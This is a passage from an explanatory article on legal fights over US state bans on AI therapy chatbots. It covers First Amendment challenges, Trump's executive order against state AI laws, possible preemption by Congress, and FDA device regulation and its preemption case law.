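If a court decided that a chatbot's output wasn't speech, a ban on the service would need only a rational basis, and the risk of a bad reply to a suicidal user would easily provide one. The state could win on that ground against a chatbot company and still lose to a human coach who challenged the same section of the Illinois act.

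AI companies have begun to test these arguments against other state laws. Elon Musk's company xAI sued Minnesota in July 2026 over a law against "nudification" tools, which create fake nude images, according to Masnick and Gellis of the technology site Techdirt. RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords, cites *Chiles* in its challenge to a New York law. As Graves and colleagues explain, RealPage says its recommendations are advice, while New York says the law regulates anticompetitive conduct and that code is functional. RealPage's request to block the law was still pending in July. A ruling that the Constitution protects advice given by software would help companies whose chatbots give advice about depression.

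### What Trump's order can do

President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws on 11 December 2025. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), calls for a "minimally burdensome" national standard in place of 50 different ones. It instructs federal officials but doesn't repeal any state law. A company fined by Illinois couldn't cite the order as a defence, because Illinois's law remains in force until a court blocks it, Congress overrides it or the state repeals it.

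| Who must act | What the order requires | What it could mean for the therapy laws |
|---|---|---|
| Attorney general | Set up a task force within 30 days to challenge state AI laws in court | A federal lawsuit, which a judge would have to decide |
| Commerce Department | List "onerous" state laws within 90 days and set conditions on some broadband money | A listed state could lose some funding |
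| Federal agencies | Consider tying grants to a state's AI laws | A state might agree not to enforce its law while it receives a grant |
| Federal Communications Commission | Consider a national disclosure standard for AI models | More relevant to disclosure rules like Utah's than to bans |
| Federal Trade Commission | Explain when federal law overrides state laws that make AI alter truthful outputs | Probably little, since claims bans mostly target misleading statements |

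The legal arguments that the order suggests for the task force don't fit the therapy laws especially well. One is that states unlawfully regulate business beyond their borders, but the bans cover only what companies offer within each state, and a company can comply by blocking users there, as Ash did. The task force could also raise the First Amendment, but it would face the same questions as a private company would.

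The order's threat to withhold broadband money could matter more than the lawsuits. A governor who doubts that a court would strike down the state's therapy law might still hesitate to risk a large grant for it. The order qualifies the threat with the words "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law", so a state that lost funding could sue to get it back.

Five of the seven states passed their laws after Trump signed the order, and all five governors signed after 11 March 2026, the deadline for the Commerce Department's list. Of the seven laws, a list published on time could have included only Nevada's and Illinois's, and the department would have had to add the other five later.

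The order singles out one state law, a Colorado act on algorithmic discrimination. In April, xAI sued to block that act, and in May Colorado repealed the provisions at issue. This may show that pressure from companies and the federal government can lead a state to repeal parts of a law, although states had their own reasons to reconsider such a complicated one. Colorado went ahead with its therapy law in June.

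### What Congress could do

Unlike the president, Congress could displace the therapy laws by passing a statute. In 2025, the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing many of their AI laws for ten years, but the Senate voted 99–1 to remove that provision. Congress doesn't appear to have passed a replacement, and most of the AI bills before it were still waiting for a committee vote in October 2026.

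Trump's order told two of his advisers to draft a new proposal for Congress that doesn't override otherwise lawful state rules on child safety, data centres or a state's own use of AI. Health isn't on that list, though the order allows for "other topics as shall be determined". These exemptions apply only to the proposal, so the task force could still challenge a state child safety law.

The exception for child safety would probably do little to help the seven states, because their laws apply to adults as well as children. A state might have to defend its law only as it applies to minors, which would leave companies free to offer AI therapy to adults.

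The outcome would depend largely on how Congress described the laws it wanted to override. If it spared rules that treat AI and people alike, Illinois would have a good argument for keeping its service ban, which also covers unlicensed humans. Nevada's product ban would be at greater risk because it applies only to AI. Even if Tennessee lost its new statute, it could still sue a company under its older consumer protection law for falsely claiming that a chatbot was a psychologist.

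### When a therapy chatbot is a medical device

Federal law already regulates some therapy chatbots. Under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, software can be a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent a disease. The FDA judges intent largely from what the company says about the product. An app that promises to treat major depression is therefore likely to be a device, while one that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to treating a disorder is not.

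This gives companies another reason to call their products wellness tools. It also partly closes a gap in the weaker state laws. In Tennessee or Colorado, a promise to reduce symptoms of depression may comply with the new state law but still make the chatbot a medical device, which the company can't legally sell without the FDA's permission. The agency doesn't always enforce its requirements against low-risk products, so some companies may make such promises anyway.

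The FDA has authorised several apps that treat mental health conditions. Rejoyn, which it cleared in 2024, offers exercises and short lessons to adults with depression who take antidepressants, but doesn't hold open-ended conversations. The FDA had not authorised any generative AI product for mental health when its Digital Health Advisory Committee met to discuss the technology on 6 November 2025.

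The FDA asked the committee to consider an imaginary chatbot that a doctor prescribes to an adult with depression. It then posed harder versions of the case, in which people could buy the chatbot without a prescription, the chatbot could diagnose them itself, or children could use it. Committee members saw a possible benefit for people who can't get therapy, but they wanted good trials, a way to bring in a human when a user was in danger, and continued monitoring after release. The committee's advice doesn't bind the FDA or the companies.

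There is little sign that the FDA has authorised a generative therapy chatbot since then. Even Therabot was still at the research stage in August 2026. Rhode Island's and Vermont's exemptions for authorised products may therefore be of no immediate use to the companies that most want them.

### Whether FDA authorisation would override a ban

If the FDA authorised a chatbot to treat depression, its maker might argue that Illinois could no longer ban it. Federal law forbids states from adding their own safety or effectiveness requirements to those the FDA has set for a device. The extent of that protection depends on the device's route to market.

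In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that full premarket approval, which the FDA requires for the riskiest devices, blocked a patient's claims under state law. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), it had allowed such claims over a device that the FDA had cleared because it was similar to an older one. A therapy chatbot would more likely take the clearance route, or the one for new devices of low or moderate risk. The FDA often attaches special conditions to these new devices, and a company could argue that the conditions override conflicting state rules, though that argument would be less certain than one based on full approval.

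Illinois could also argue that its act is a licensing rule rather than a device rule, because it reserves therapy for licensed people. The FDA's regulations generally leave the licensing of health professions to the states. Nevada would find this harder to argue because its ban is directed at AI systems themselves.

The company could also argue that a state can't ban what the FDA has found safe and effective enough to sell. Courts have disagreed about this argument in drug cases. In 2014, a federal judge in *Zogenix v. Patrick* blocked Massachusetts from banning an FDA-approved opioid painkiller. In *GenBioPro v. Raynes* (2025), a federal appeals court let West Virginia restrict the abortion drug mifepristone despite its FDA approval.

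Illinois would probably prefer the West Virginia case, because Illinois's therapy law also regulates who may provide a kind of care. But West Virginia's restrictions were part of a general law on abortion, which states have long controlled. A company with an FDA-authorised chatbot would argue that Illinois simply disagreed with the agency about whether the product was safe. The Illinois department promoted the act as protection from unregulated products, which could support the company's argument because an authorised chatbot would no longer be unregulated.
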